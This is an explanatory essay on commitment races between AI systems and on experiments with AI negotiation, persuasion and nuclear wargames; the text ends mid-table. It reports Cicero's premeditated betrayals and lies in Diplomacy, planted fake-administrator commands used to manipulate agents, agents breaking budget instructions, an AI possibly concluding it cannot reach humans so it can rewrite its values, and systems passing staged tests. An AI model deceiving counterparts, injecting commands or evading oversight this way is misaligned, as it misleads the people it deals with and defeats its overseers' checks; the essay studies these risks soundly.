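Fast commitments are dangerous when each side can bind itself before it sees that the other has done so. Suppose each side becomes able to commit at some random moment in the same 24 hours, and does so at once unless it has already seen the other's commitment. If a commitment takes an hour to arrive and be checked, both sides bind themselves in about 8 per cent of cases. If AI cuts the 24 hours to two and the delay is still an hour, the figure is 75 per cent. This is an upper limit, because a careful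 side would hold back more often as the risk grew. But a side that is sure its rival will commit at the first opportunity gets a payoff of only 0.3 by waiting, so it does better to commit as long as the chance of both sides binding themselves is below 57 per cent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

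To avoid disaster, each AI could add an escape clause, demanding 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But the Center argues that an AI might expect its rival to exploit the clause by making a high demand, and might therefore prefer a commitment with no exceptions. In the game above, a side known to back down when it sees the other's commitment will get 0.3.

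### How firmly software can bind itself

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that costly fights over threats, which are fairly rare in human society, will stay rare with advanced AI. A software agent can make a devastating commitment by altering its code, whereas people can't resolve to do something for life just because it would be useful. The agent may also find it easier to convince others that the commitment is real. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because their threats could be more devastating. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no government is above them, as between states.

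His claim about credibility is the weakest of these. It's easy to change a program and much harder to convince a suspicious rival that the program will do what its owner says. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post from 2020, reviews the ways advanced AI systems could make credible commitments and finds a serious drawback in each. The table summarises the post.

| Mechanism | Why others might believe it | Main weakness |
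|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | They can read the system's code or goals | Large trained systems may be as opaque to each other as brains, and a system may have set a trap elsewhere before opening itself to inspection |
| Central arbitrator | A far more powerful system, built jointly, checks what each party intends | It costs a great deal, and may still fail to read a complicated system |
| Network of trust | Two parties that can't read each other both trust a third | The links depend on shared history or design |
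| Automatic device | Simple machinery responds to a fixed trigger | It can't adapt to events its designers didn't foresee or represent complicated deals |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives does the bargaining | The agent may be as hard to read as its owner |
| Repeated dealings | A party that breaks its word loses later deals | A party may behave well until the stakes are high enough to cheat |

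The post uses a nematode worm with 302 neurons to show how hard it is to read a mind from its structure. Researchers know how the neurons are connected but still can't explain most of what the worm does. A commenter objected that researchers don't know the strength of those connections, whereas two neural networks could share everything about themselves. Each could then run copies of the other in staged situations, such as one with a good chance to betray a partner, and watch what happened. This might work, but an untrustworthy system that could tell a staged situation from a real one would also pass the test.

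The post also argues that most of the mechanisms favour cooperation, because they need some effort from the party that is supposed to believe the commitment. A buyer will gladly check that a seller can deliver, but the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is real. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that obliges him to kill his hostages. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because anyone can see what they do. They are too crude for most trade agreements but suit destructive threats, as the Soviet Perimeter system shows, so the commitments they most easily make credible are among the most dangerous.

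### Making a collision less costly

If both sides might commit at the same time, they could agree in advance to make the result less destructive. Such an agreement could be a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. It is attractive because the parties needn't agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

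In one version, simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose this raises each side's payoff when both commit in the game above from 0 to 0.35. If each side still commits 40 per cent of the time, its expected payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.476.

But both sides held back because they feared getting nothing. Once each side gets 0.35 when both commit, committing is better whatever the other side does. It brings 0.7 instead of 0.5 if the other holds back, and 0.35 instead of 0.3 if the other commits. Both sides then always commit, and each gets 0.35, which is less than it got before anyone tried to help. The next table gives the results for other payoffs.

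| Payoff to each side if both commit | Each expects, if behaviour stays the same | How often each commits, if behaviour adjusts | Each then expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.420 | 40% | 0.420 |
| 0.10 | 0.436 | 50% | 0.400 |
| 0.20 | 0.452 | 67% | 0.367 |
| 0.30 | 0.468 | 100% | 0.300 |
| 0.35 | 0.476 | 100% | 0.350 |
| 0.45 | 0.492 | 100% | 0.450 |

If both sides adjust their behaviour, softening the collision leaves them both worse off than not softening it, unless the payoff from a double commitment rises above 0.42. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks once they are insured against them.

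One answer is to improve every outcome in proportion, so that the choice each side faces stays the same. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) illustrates this with two countries that claim the same part of a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can press its claim by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If both make announcements, they share control, which is worth 2 to each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. Each country thinks it is likely to get nearly 5, so they can't agree on any single settlement.

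The two countries can agree to play a token game instead. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, then they reveal the papers together and act as they promised beforehand. If both wrote "announcement", each gets 3.2. If only one wrote "navy", it gets 5 and the other gets 2. The extra value comes from letting one country, chosen by lottery, control the whole seaway, which is worth more in total than the disputed part alone. Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2, so a country that would have sent its navy has the same reason to write "navy", and it does at least as well as in the original game whatever the other writes.

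By that rule, two "navy" papers should be worth −4 to each country. (The paper gives −5.5, which seems to be a slip.) To produce −4, the countries could toss a coin and either share control or fight a real naval war. The scheme makes a clash less damaging, but some damage must remain, or both countries would write "navy" every time. It is hard to imagine two governments going to war because of a coin toss when both could see that they had no other reason to fight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld say that courts or damage to a party's reputation could enforce such promises, but courts can't enforce a promise between states to go to war.

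This method cannot help in the commitment game. Three of the four outcomes already share out the whole prize, so neither side can gain there unless the other loses. A rule that multiplies payoffs by one constant and adds another, and leaves 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 unchanged, must also leave the 0 from mutual commitment unchanged. The 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggests a way round this, in which the players sell an outside party a contract that depends on how the token game ends. The two sides could agree that, if both write "commit", they will settle peacefully and give the buyer the whole prize. The buyer expects this to happen 16 per cent of the time, so the contract is worth 0.16, which the sides split. Each side is then 0.08 better off in every outcome, so its reasons for committing or holding back do not change, and its expected payoff rises to 0.50.

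This solves the moral hazard in theory, but a buyer would have to trust the two sides not to secretly agree to avoid the only outcome in which it gets paid. Both sides would also have to give up the prize when the time came, which is easier to imagine if the prize is money than if it is a coastline.

Another proposal is the surrogate goal, in which an agent gives its successor a new concern that matters very slightly more to the successor than its real goal, so that anyone making threats will target the new concern. For example, a government might instruct its AI delegate to treat a threat against an empty ship as seriously as a threat against a ship with a crew. The delegate would give way just as often as before, but when it refused, the rival would sink the empty ship instead of the crewed one.

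The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda is largely about whether parties would adopt such schemes. An agent might worry that its counterpart will demand more once both have signed up, or that a counterpart who stays out will bargain harder against those who join. The parties might also insist on different schemes, which would recreate the bargaining problem they were trying to solve.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by Anthony Di Giovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, addresses these worries with programs that can renegotiate. Each program keeps its original demand, but if two such programs end up in conflict, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. For example, if one AI demands half of something and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device, both could propose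 an ordinary fight without the device. The Center reports that, under the paper's assumptions, each party prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded.

Some of those assumptions are strong. The parties must commit independently and be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. They also must not expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against them. The Center wants to find out which of these assumptions it can relax.

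The Center is also trying to define what it means for a party not to take advantage of the scheme. One possible test is that a party must make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had stayed out. A stricter test is that it must make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. Suppose a party demands 60 per cent whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the other wouldn't. It passes the first test and fails the second. The Center hasn't decided whether the stricter test is necessary.

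The commitment game suggests that it is. When both sides expect a payoff of 0.35 from a double commitment, each commits every time. Both pass the weaker test, because they choose independently and neither is reacting to what the other has signed. But without the scheme, each would have committed only 40 per cent of the time, and both would have ended up with more.

The Center also worries that developers could rule out these schemes by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed the people who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add little risk. This may underestimate the risk, since an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons would have a motive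 to conclude that it could not reach any humans.

The Center plans to test whether current models endorse rash commitments or misunderstand safe Pareto improvements. It will also study what could prevent the use of these improvements and make a case to AI companies for keeping the option open. It is preparing to hand some of the research to AI systems, but as of April 2026 its researchers had found models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material. The Center calls this impression anecdotal.

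### Whether capable AI would solve the problem itself

AI systems powerful enough to fight a catastrophic war might also be clever enough to avoid one. The Center itself expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this overwhelmingly likely. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argues more confidently that artificial superintelligence (ASI) can solve commitment races.

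The post denies that there is any real time pressure. It mainly concerns superintelligences that never meet and learn about each other only by running simulations. Each can finish its own commitment without hurry before looking at the other's. Since both know this, both will choose demands that are likely to be compatible, and they can add a penalty that keeps the loss from a small mismatch small. Suppose each commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, a modest loss.

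However, the penalty works only for small mismatches. Under the same rule, two demands of 60 per cent leave each side with 20 per cent, and two demands of two thirds or more leave both with nothing. The post relies on superintelligent parties guessing each other's demands closely.

Its author soon became less sure, and on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because a party might accidentally imagine its rival accurately and so expose itself to the rival's threats. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A party could gain by adding a clause to its commitment that says it will yield to any opponent that became immovable before that opponent could have known about the clause. The clause seems to have no downside, because it never rewards anyone for responding to it. But if clever parties add it, an opponent that makes itself immovable without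 thinking will win after all, and the race to commit resumes. The author still thought the penalty scheme might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

Di Giovanni gives a more general reply in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). As in Fearon's account, a party that is still uncertain about the other can find it worth risking war, even though some deal would have been better for both. In the commitment game, 16 per cent of cases end in impasse even though nobody makes a mistake.

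Di Giovanni also responds to a popular proposal to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. In the commitment game, a side that considers 0.5 fair would accept a demand for 0.7 slightly less than 71 per cent of the time. The side demanding 0.7 would then expect a little under 0.5, so it would do better to ask for half. This deters a rival that adjusts its demand to the policy. But the side using the policy deliberately does not adjust to its rival, for fear of exploitation, and Di Giovanni sees no reason to be confident that the rival will be more accommodating. If the rival has already bound itself to demanding 0.7, the policy leads to impasse nearly 30 per cent of the time. Even so, he thinks extreme demands will be unusual, because a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair one, and he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on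 the whole.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues against leaving the problem to future AI systems. In his view, Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of resolving the Cuban missile crisis even if both had been superintelligent. If two parties favour different reasonable settlements, or start with different beliefs about how likely the other is to be bluffing, they may not be able to reason their way to agreement, because no rule of rationality picks out one settlement or one set of starting beliefs. They could bargain over which rule to use, but each rule favours one of them, so this creates another bargaining problem, and so on without end.

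Torges thinks the problem would be worst between systems trained separately by different developers. He cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42 to 48 per cent, while in fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. People who have learned different ideas of a fair offer would waste money if they played each other, and separately trained systems might do the same with more at stake. Torges regards the evidence from games between people of different cultures as weak, since distrust of strangers could also explain the results.

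Torges accepts that advanced systems might escape the regress by deliberating about which rule is reasonable and settling on one acceptable to both. He claims only that their training doesn't guarantee this, and that training may already have fixed their views before they meet.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents each provide half of a service, and the whole is only as good as the worse half. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7. Its payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus 4 if its own half is the worse one or plus 2 if the halves are equal, so both agents care about almost the same thing as their users. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other drops to 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the users get nothing. With enough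 levels of quality, the same result holds however small the gap between the agents' interests and their users'.

The example disproves the idea that aligning each system separately is enough, but it is weaker evidence about commitment races. Here everyone would prefer both to choose 7, and the only thing missing is a way to guarantee it. An agreement of the form "I will choose 7 if you do" would solve this, and Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss programs that can read each other's code and cooperate on such terms. Di Giovanni draws the same distinction. Conditional commitments solve problems in which the parties agree on the best outcome, and better technology makes these commitments easier to use. In a commitment race, the parties want different outcomes, and greater ability to commit makes the race dangerous.

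### What carries over to states

Much of this literature is about agents that can rewrite themselves, and some of it doesn't apply to governments. A cabinet can't edit its own values to give itself a surrogate goal, and it can't hand over a readable copy of how it makes decisions. Diplomacy also has no counterpart to the scenarios in which minds influence each other through simulation alone. The defence that the 2025 post relies on doesn't carry over either, because a superintelligence may be able to avoid looking at its rival until it is ready, but a government can hardly avoid hearing a public ultimatum.

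The advantage of moving first applies to states, as Schelling's work shows, and so does the danger of moving at the same time. States also disagree sincerely about what is fair. Token games need only verifiable promises, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld stress that the original parties can play them without delegating to an AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk names two historical precedents for less destructive conflict: single combat and "counting coup", a custom in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It adds that both differ from the modern case in important ways. For example, an army whose champion loses can still fight.

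Governments are also less firm than Kokotajlo's agents. A leader who has sworn never to give way can find a way to back down without losing face, and a successor can drop the promise. This makes their threats less credible, but it also makes incompatible commitments more likely to produce a crisis than a war. Governments lose some of this protection if they hand a commitment to an AI executor so that rivals will believe it. They then face the problems of self-modifying agents but lack abilities, such as reading each other's code, that might help those agents cooperate.

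Agreeing early may reduce the risk. Torges argues that developers are better placed to agree than their future systems will be, because they don't yet know which arrangement would favour them. He cites the political scientist Oran Young, who observed that negotiators have reason to explore when they can't see the exact limits of a possible deal, but turn quickly to strategic commitments when they can. Governments should likewise find it easier to agree on how to settle disputes before they know which of them will have the better AI. Torges's own simple model suggests that they may still fail if the race is close, because each side then chooses before it has seen what the other did. If one side is clearly ahead, the other can see its choice and adapt.

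## Experiments with AI systems that negotiate, bluff and persuade

The theory assumes that AI systems can read an opponent, win concessions and get their statements taken seriously. Researchers have tested these skills mostly in games, in haggling over goods and in conversations with volunteers. The best-known early test used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each running a European power, fight for control of a map. In each turn the players talk privately in pairs, then all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. Their promises are not binding, but players have a strong reason to seek allies because one player's army can support another's attack.

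### How Cicero played

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first AI system to play Diplomacy with people at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combines a language model that writes messages with a planner that chooses moves.

The team trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 online games. They labelled each message with the moves that its sender and recipient would most probably make if the conversation ended there. During a game, the planner steers the language model by giving it a move for the sender and one for the recipient, which the team together calls an intent. For example, if the plan is to move into Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, the language model writes a message asking the neighbour for support.

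The planner begins by predicting what everyone else will do. It treats each player as trying to maximise *u* − λ*D*, where *u* is the player's expected score and *D* measures how far the player's strategy departs from what people usually do in that position after that conversation. If the weight λ is large, the planner expects players to act as people typically do, and if it is small, it expects them to do whatever raises their expected score. If a rival promises to withdraw but would gain by attacking, the planner rates an attack as more likely than the conversation alone would suggest. Cicero does this without separately judging whether the promise is a lie. Fearon's governments similarly discount assurances that carry no penalty if false.

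Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan, or would lower the expected score of the intended move, for instance by warning a player Cicero plans to attack.

The human data mattered. An earlier program, which learned by playing against itself, was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly when playing with several people, because it had not learned what human allies expect. Hammond and colleagues warn about this weakness from narrow training.

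Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played five or more. No message in the games suggested that an opponent had realised Cicero was a machine.

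The score does not show how much Cicero owed to its conversation and how much to its tactics. The league also differed from diplomacy between states in ways that made betrayal less risky. Negotiating turns lasted five minutes, and players could not see each other's usernames, so breaking a promise in one game had few consequences in the next, whereas foreign ministries deal with the same counterparts for decades.

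### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". To do this, they trained the model that produced the intent labels only on situations where players seemed to be truthful about their orders. During play, they gave the language model Cicero's actual planned move for the current turn. They also expected honesty to benefit Cicero, and Meta's page about the project has a passage headed "Using honesty as a tactic".

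Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined records of the games and found several cases that don't fit this description. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this can't have been a change of mind, because Cicero planned the betrayal before making the promise. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first, which is the same reasoning Fearon's gunslingers use. When a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

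"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on whether Cicero knew that its promise to England was false.

The survey gives examples but no rate, so it doesn't show that Cicero lied often, and "largely honest" could still be right. The examples do contradict the stronger claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". Cicero's design could produce both the honesty and the betrayals. Its messages followed its real plan only for the current turn, and the moves it assumed for later turns came from a model that imitates human players, who often lie in Diplomacy. It recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a promise could be true when sent and no longer match the plan a minute later. It also gave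 the conversation less weight in choosing its own moves than in predicting those of others, so in effect it expected other players to follow through on their talks more faithfully than it did.

A government's AI delegate could have the same fault. It could always report its plans truthfully and still be an unreliable partner, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Even if a government truthfully told a rival that its delegate had been through honesty training, the rival might have little reason to feel reassured.

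### Friendliness, pressure and planted commands

Meta built Cicero specifically to play Diplomacy, while the test harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets any large language model play the game and exchange messages. In one persuasion experiment, each model was assigned a single tactic at a time, with 20 trials for each, to win over players run by a small model, Mistral-Small. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely worked, while deception and displays of regret did better. A fake order from the game's administrator, telling the target to obey the sender, succeeded about as often as the best of these tactics and shifted the target's allegiance more than twice as far. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders. GPT-4.1-mini hardly shifted any target's allegiance without the fake order.

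The experiment targeted only one small model, so it provides little evidence of how larger models respond, and even less of how ministers do. But a planted command is a kind of manipulation that human diplomacy lacks, because an ambassador would ignore a note ordering him to obey its sender.

Planted commands also did well in a much larger contest. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent then faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In the others, a landlord and a tenant, or a recruiter and a job candidate, bargained over several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions.

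A different model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often and, in negotiations over several issues, earned more points overall, but they got less from the deals they made. Dominant agents got more from their deals, but the two sides together got less. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached agreement.

These are correlations, and people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. If the pattern carries over to states, warmth would help most in a crisis, when failing to agree is the worst outcome, and dominance would suit a government that can do without a deal. Tone may well matter less between states, though, because a friendly note is cheap talk, which governments in Fearon's account ignore.

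The agent that claimed the most for itself sent messages containing commands that made its opponent reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever the opponent then proposed something worse, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question borrowed from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that each bargainer controls what it discloses about its limits, but this agent made its opponent disclose them.

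The trick ruined the agent's overall ranking, because opposing agents rated their satisfaction with the negotiation and it came in the bottom 4 per cent. The winning agent reasoned at length before each negotiation about its goals, its limits and the other side's probable priorities, and its instructions included safeguards to keep that reasoning from its opponents. It was in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the contest, so even good agents often failed to reach one.

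Governments that expect to deal with each other for years have reason to care whether a counterpart is satisfied, but a government in a single high-stakes confrontation may not. The danger also extends beyond AI delegates, because a command planted in a rival's notes could distort the summary an AI adviser writes for officials. However, the contest used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and does not show whether larger models with better defences would also be vulnerable.

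### Stronger models against weaker ones

Measuring the advantage of a better model requires negotiations between different models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different buyer budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

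Stronger models got better terms. The researchers compared results on 39 cases that every pairing they compared had settled, with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as the baseline. Weaker buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1 to 2 per cent more than in the baseline. Weaker sellers facing it got 7 to 14 per cent less, and since their costs were the same, their profits must have fallen by a larger share. In a family of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better terms as both buyers and sellers.

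Holding out for the best price was not always the most profitable strategy. The o3 model was the toughest bargainer as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 balanced price against the risk of losing the sale and earned the highest total profit of any model, 13 times that of GPT-3.5. A state that demands too much also risks losing a deal, and the result may be war.

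The weaker models also broke their instructions more often. As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent, while o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each did so in below 3 per cent. Some buyers revealed their budgets despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then raised its price to match, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. Others kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named its final price. Ministers could overrule a delegate that conceded something the cabinet had ruled out, at least before signature, but they could not take back a red line that it had revealed.

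AI buyers with smaller budgets got bigger discounts, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. Zhu and colleagues think the models bargain less hard when they have money to spare. Part of the gap arises because a buyer that cannot spend more has to refuse a smaller discount. But Schelling would have expected that effect too, and the result suggests that a government should be slow to give an AI delegate generous limits.

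In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents running on the company's Claude models buy and sell their actual belongings in December 2025. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some participants, without knowing it, were represented by Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others by the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a substantial advantage given the median price of $12. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

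The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale on which 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. A few dollars between colleagues may not be worth noticing, and a foreign ministry would examine a treaty much more closely. But these participants could compare the two results side by side, whereas a government sees only the treaty it got.

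Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, after controlling for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found gains for dominant agents, but their contestants had days to refine their instructions, while Anthropic's participants gave theirs in interviews of less than ten minutes. Anthropic's market of 69 people could also easily have been too small to reveal a small effect.

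The advantage of stronger models may have little to do with understanding what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about what their negotiating partner valued. The agents modelled these preferences accurately and early on, but the informed side did not reliably do better. Agents often gave the partner what it wanted without getting anything they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. When agents had to state what they wanted for each concession, individual moves looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. *Project Deal* contains a consistent example, in which an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and got $35.

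In the worked example of the two states, A used each assessment of B to choose a suitable demand. The agents in this test assessed their opponents correctly but often failed to choose a suitable demand. This is mildly reassuring about AI delegates, at least until developers fix the problem. It is not reassuring about AI advisers, because an official given an accurate assessment of a rival could work out the demand without help.

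*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, an August 2026 paper on bargaining in supply chains, points to delay as another weakness. It compares language models with ideal bargainers that update their beliefs perfectly, in negotiations where the bargainers have private information. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases and secured 95.4 per cent of the available value, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal bargainers. Once delay was taken into account, the models kept only 66.2 per cent of the value, compared with 96.4 per cent for the ideal bargainers. More capable models secured more value and were less likely to accept a contract that left them worse off than no deal. Two extra rounds would hardly matter in talks that last for years, but they could matter a great deal while armies were mobilising.

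### Persuading people

A government could also use AI to persuade a rival's officials or public. The strongest evidence on this comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

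The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted it. The coached debaters are compared with the AI in their own experiment, and the other groups with the AI's average over all three experiments.

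| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

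The AI's messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

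In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off within months. When the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

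Hackenburg and colleagues warn that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that an AI might not beat persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Officials are also harder to persuade than online volunteers, because they have instructions and colleagues who can spend days checking a rival's claims, which would remove much of the AI's advantage of speed. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The experiments measured opinions on policy, but a government deciding whether to believe a threat has to judge whether the sender would fight, and a long list of facts about the dispute does not show that.

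The public is an easier target. A rival could use AI conversations to reduce the public anger that constrains a leader, or to turn voters against a treaty. An effect of two points after some months might matter if a government could reach millions of people, but the researchers do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and platforms may refuse access to foreign persuaders. They also point out that if both sides can use the best models, power may pass to the companies that build them, which decide what positions a model will argue for. A foreign ministry that rented its model from a company in a rival's country would have to take this into account.

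## Crisis simulations in which language models play rival states

In most of those experiments, the worst possible outcome was no agreement. Researchers have also had language models run imaginary governments that can use sanctions, invasions and nuclear weapons against each other. The best-known of these simulations is a tournament that Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published in February 2026. Press reports said AI had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his games.

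### The first wargames

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe an influential early simulation that Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors ran in 2024. A single model played eight countries at once for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera's team tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards a model for the kinds of answers people rate highly.

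The models still took peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Xu and co-authors got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

Max Lamparth and co-authors (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. All these models are now several generations old. Payne wanted longer contests between newer models, in which players could build and exploit reputations.

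### How Payne's tournament worked

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two invented nuclear powers, which Payne loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, and State Beta had the larger army. Payne made Alpha's president cautious and worried about his image, and Beta's premier unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take big risks.

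Each turn had three phases. The model first assessed the situation, its rival's honesty and its own judgement. It then forecast the rival's next move. Finally it chose a public signal, which stated what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each option had a number, but the models received only the descriptions. The table lists some of the options.

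| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
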